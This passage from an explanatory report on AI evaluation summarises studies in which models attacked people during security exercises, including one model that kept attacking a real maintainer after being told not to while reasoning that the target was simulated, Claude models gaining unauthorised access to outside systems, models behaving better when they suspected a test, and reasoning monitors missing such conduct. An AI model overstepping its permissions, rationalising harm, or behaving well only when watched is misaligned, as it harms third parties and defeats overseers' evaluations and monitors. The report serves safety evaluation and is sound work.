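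AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that AISI tests under such permissive conditions to find out what models can do, including for an attacker. These conditions are suitable for measuring capability, but they make the results harder to use as evidence of how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use. The Record reports that AISI acknowledged its own design choices had partly enabled the conduct. AISI also said it hadn't expected anything so severe.

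During the attack, the model described the maintainer as a simulated character. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether this was an honest mistake and the model would have stopped if it had known the truth. They replayed the episode in a simulation at AISI. Agents on long tasks periodically replace their history with a summary, and the researchers edited this summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. As they added more evidence, the model said more often, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person. But it continued attacking in every run, even after 16 such edits. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

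An honest mistake is therefore a poor explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect "motivated reasoning", in which the model tends to reach whatever conclusion lets it continue the task. For example, it often inferred from a file meant for AI coding assistants that the maintainer was an AI, although a human programmer who used such assistants would have the same file. All the plainly invalid reasons they found were for thinking that the maintainer was simulated.

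An evaluator who had relied on the model's answers would have judged it much safer than it was. The questionnaires about sexism and racism were similarly a poor guide to what models did in practical tasks.

### When a model suspects a test

To see whether the problem was more widespread, the same researchers put eight models through 100 simulated security exercises and counted how often each one tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. When a model didn't try, they searched its written reasoning for an explanation.

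| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for stopping in other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
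| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both have a rate of 0%, but they may call for different decisions, which makes that rate a "mixed fibre" in Mansouri and Arai's terms. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it met or expected obstacles, so it might attack if the attack were easier. Opus 5.5 mostly stopped because the attack was out of bounds.

The low rates of the newer Anthropic models are hard to interpret for another reason. A model may suspect that someone is testing its conduct, and behave better than it otherwise would. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs, while the newer Anthropic models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the improvement is better alignment and how much is better recognition of tests. Some invented figures show how recognition alone could produce a large apparent improvement:

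| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which it mentions a test of its conduct | 50 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
| Misconduct in those runs | 0 of 50 | 0 of 95 |
| Misconduct in the other runs | 20 of 50 | 2 of 5 |
| Misconduct overall | 20% | 2% |

The overall rate falls by nine tenths, although both models misbehave in 40% of the runs in which they don't mention a test. Separating out these runs helps, but five runs are far too few for a reliable estimate, and a model may recognise a test without writing that down.

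Conversely, a model may behave worse in a test than in real use if it takes the test for a simulation in which nobody can get hurt. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. Its 32% attack rate may therefore overestimate what it would do on a real network, although the attacks still broke the rules of the exercise.

A model that misbehaves while saying that nothing is real may be wrong, so it would be rash to dismiss its misconduct. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The exercise instructions told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misconduct as important evidence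 even when the model said it was in a simulation. Good conduct deserves less weight when the model has recognised that it is being tested.

False beliefs of this kind can also undermine safeguards that monitor a model's reasoning for signs of trouble. If a model has convinced itself that its target is simulated, its reasoning may look innocent. Järviniemi and colleagues report that, for this reason, Anthropic's after-the-fact monitoring would probably have missed Mythos 5's conduct in one of the company's own incidents. If the same bad reasoning causes both the misbehavior and the monitor's failure, a developer can't estimate the risk of undetected misbehavior by multiplying the chance that the model misbehaves by the monitor's average failure rate.

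All these results come from security exercises, and Järviniemi and colleagues offer no evidence about how far they extend to other work. They are a reason to be careful about what an agent can reach, but not to expect that a model translating benefits letters will attack anybody. The benefits office can't measure a rare propensity with a few hundred letters, but it can run the agent on a machine that has no open internet access and can't send post. That protection doesn't depend on whether the model behaves well because of its training or because it has noticed a test.
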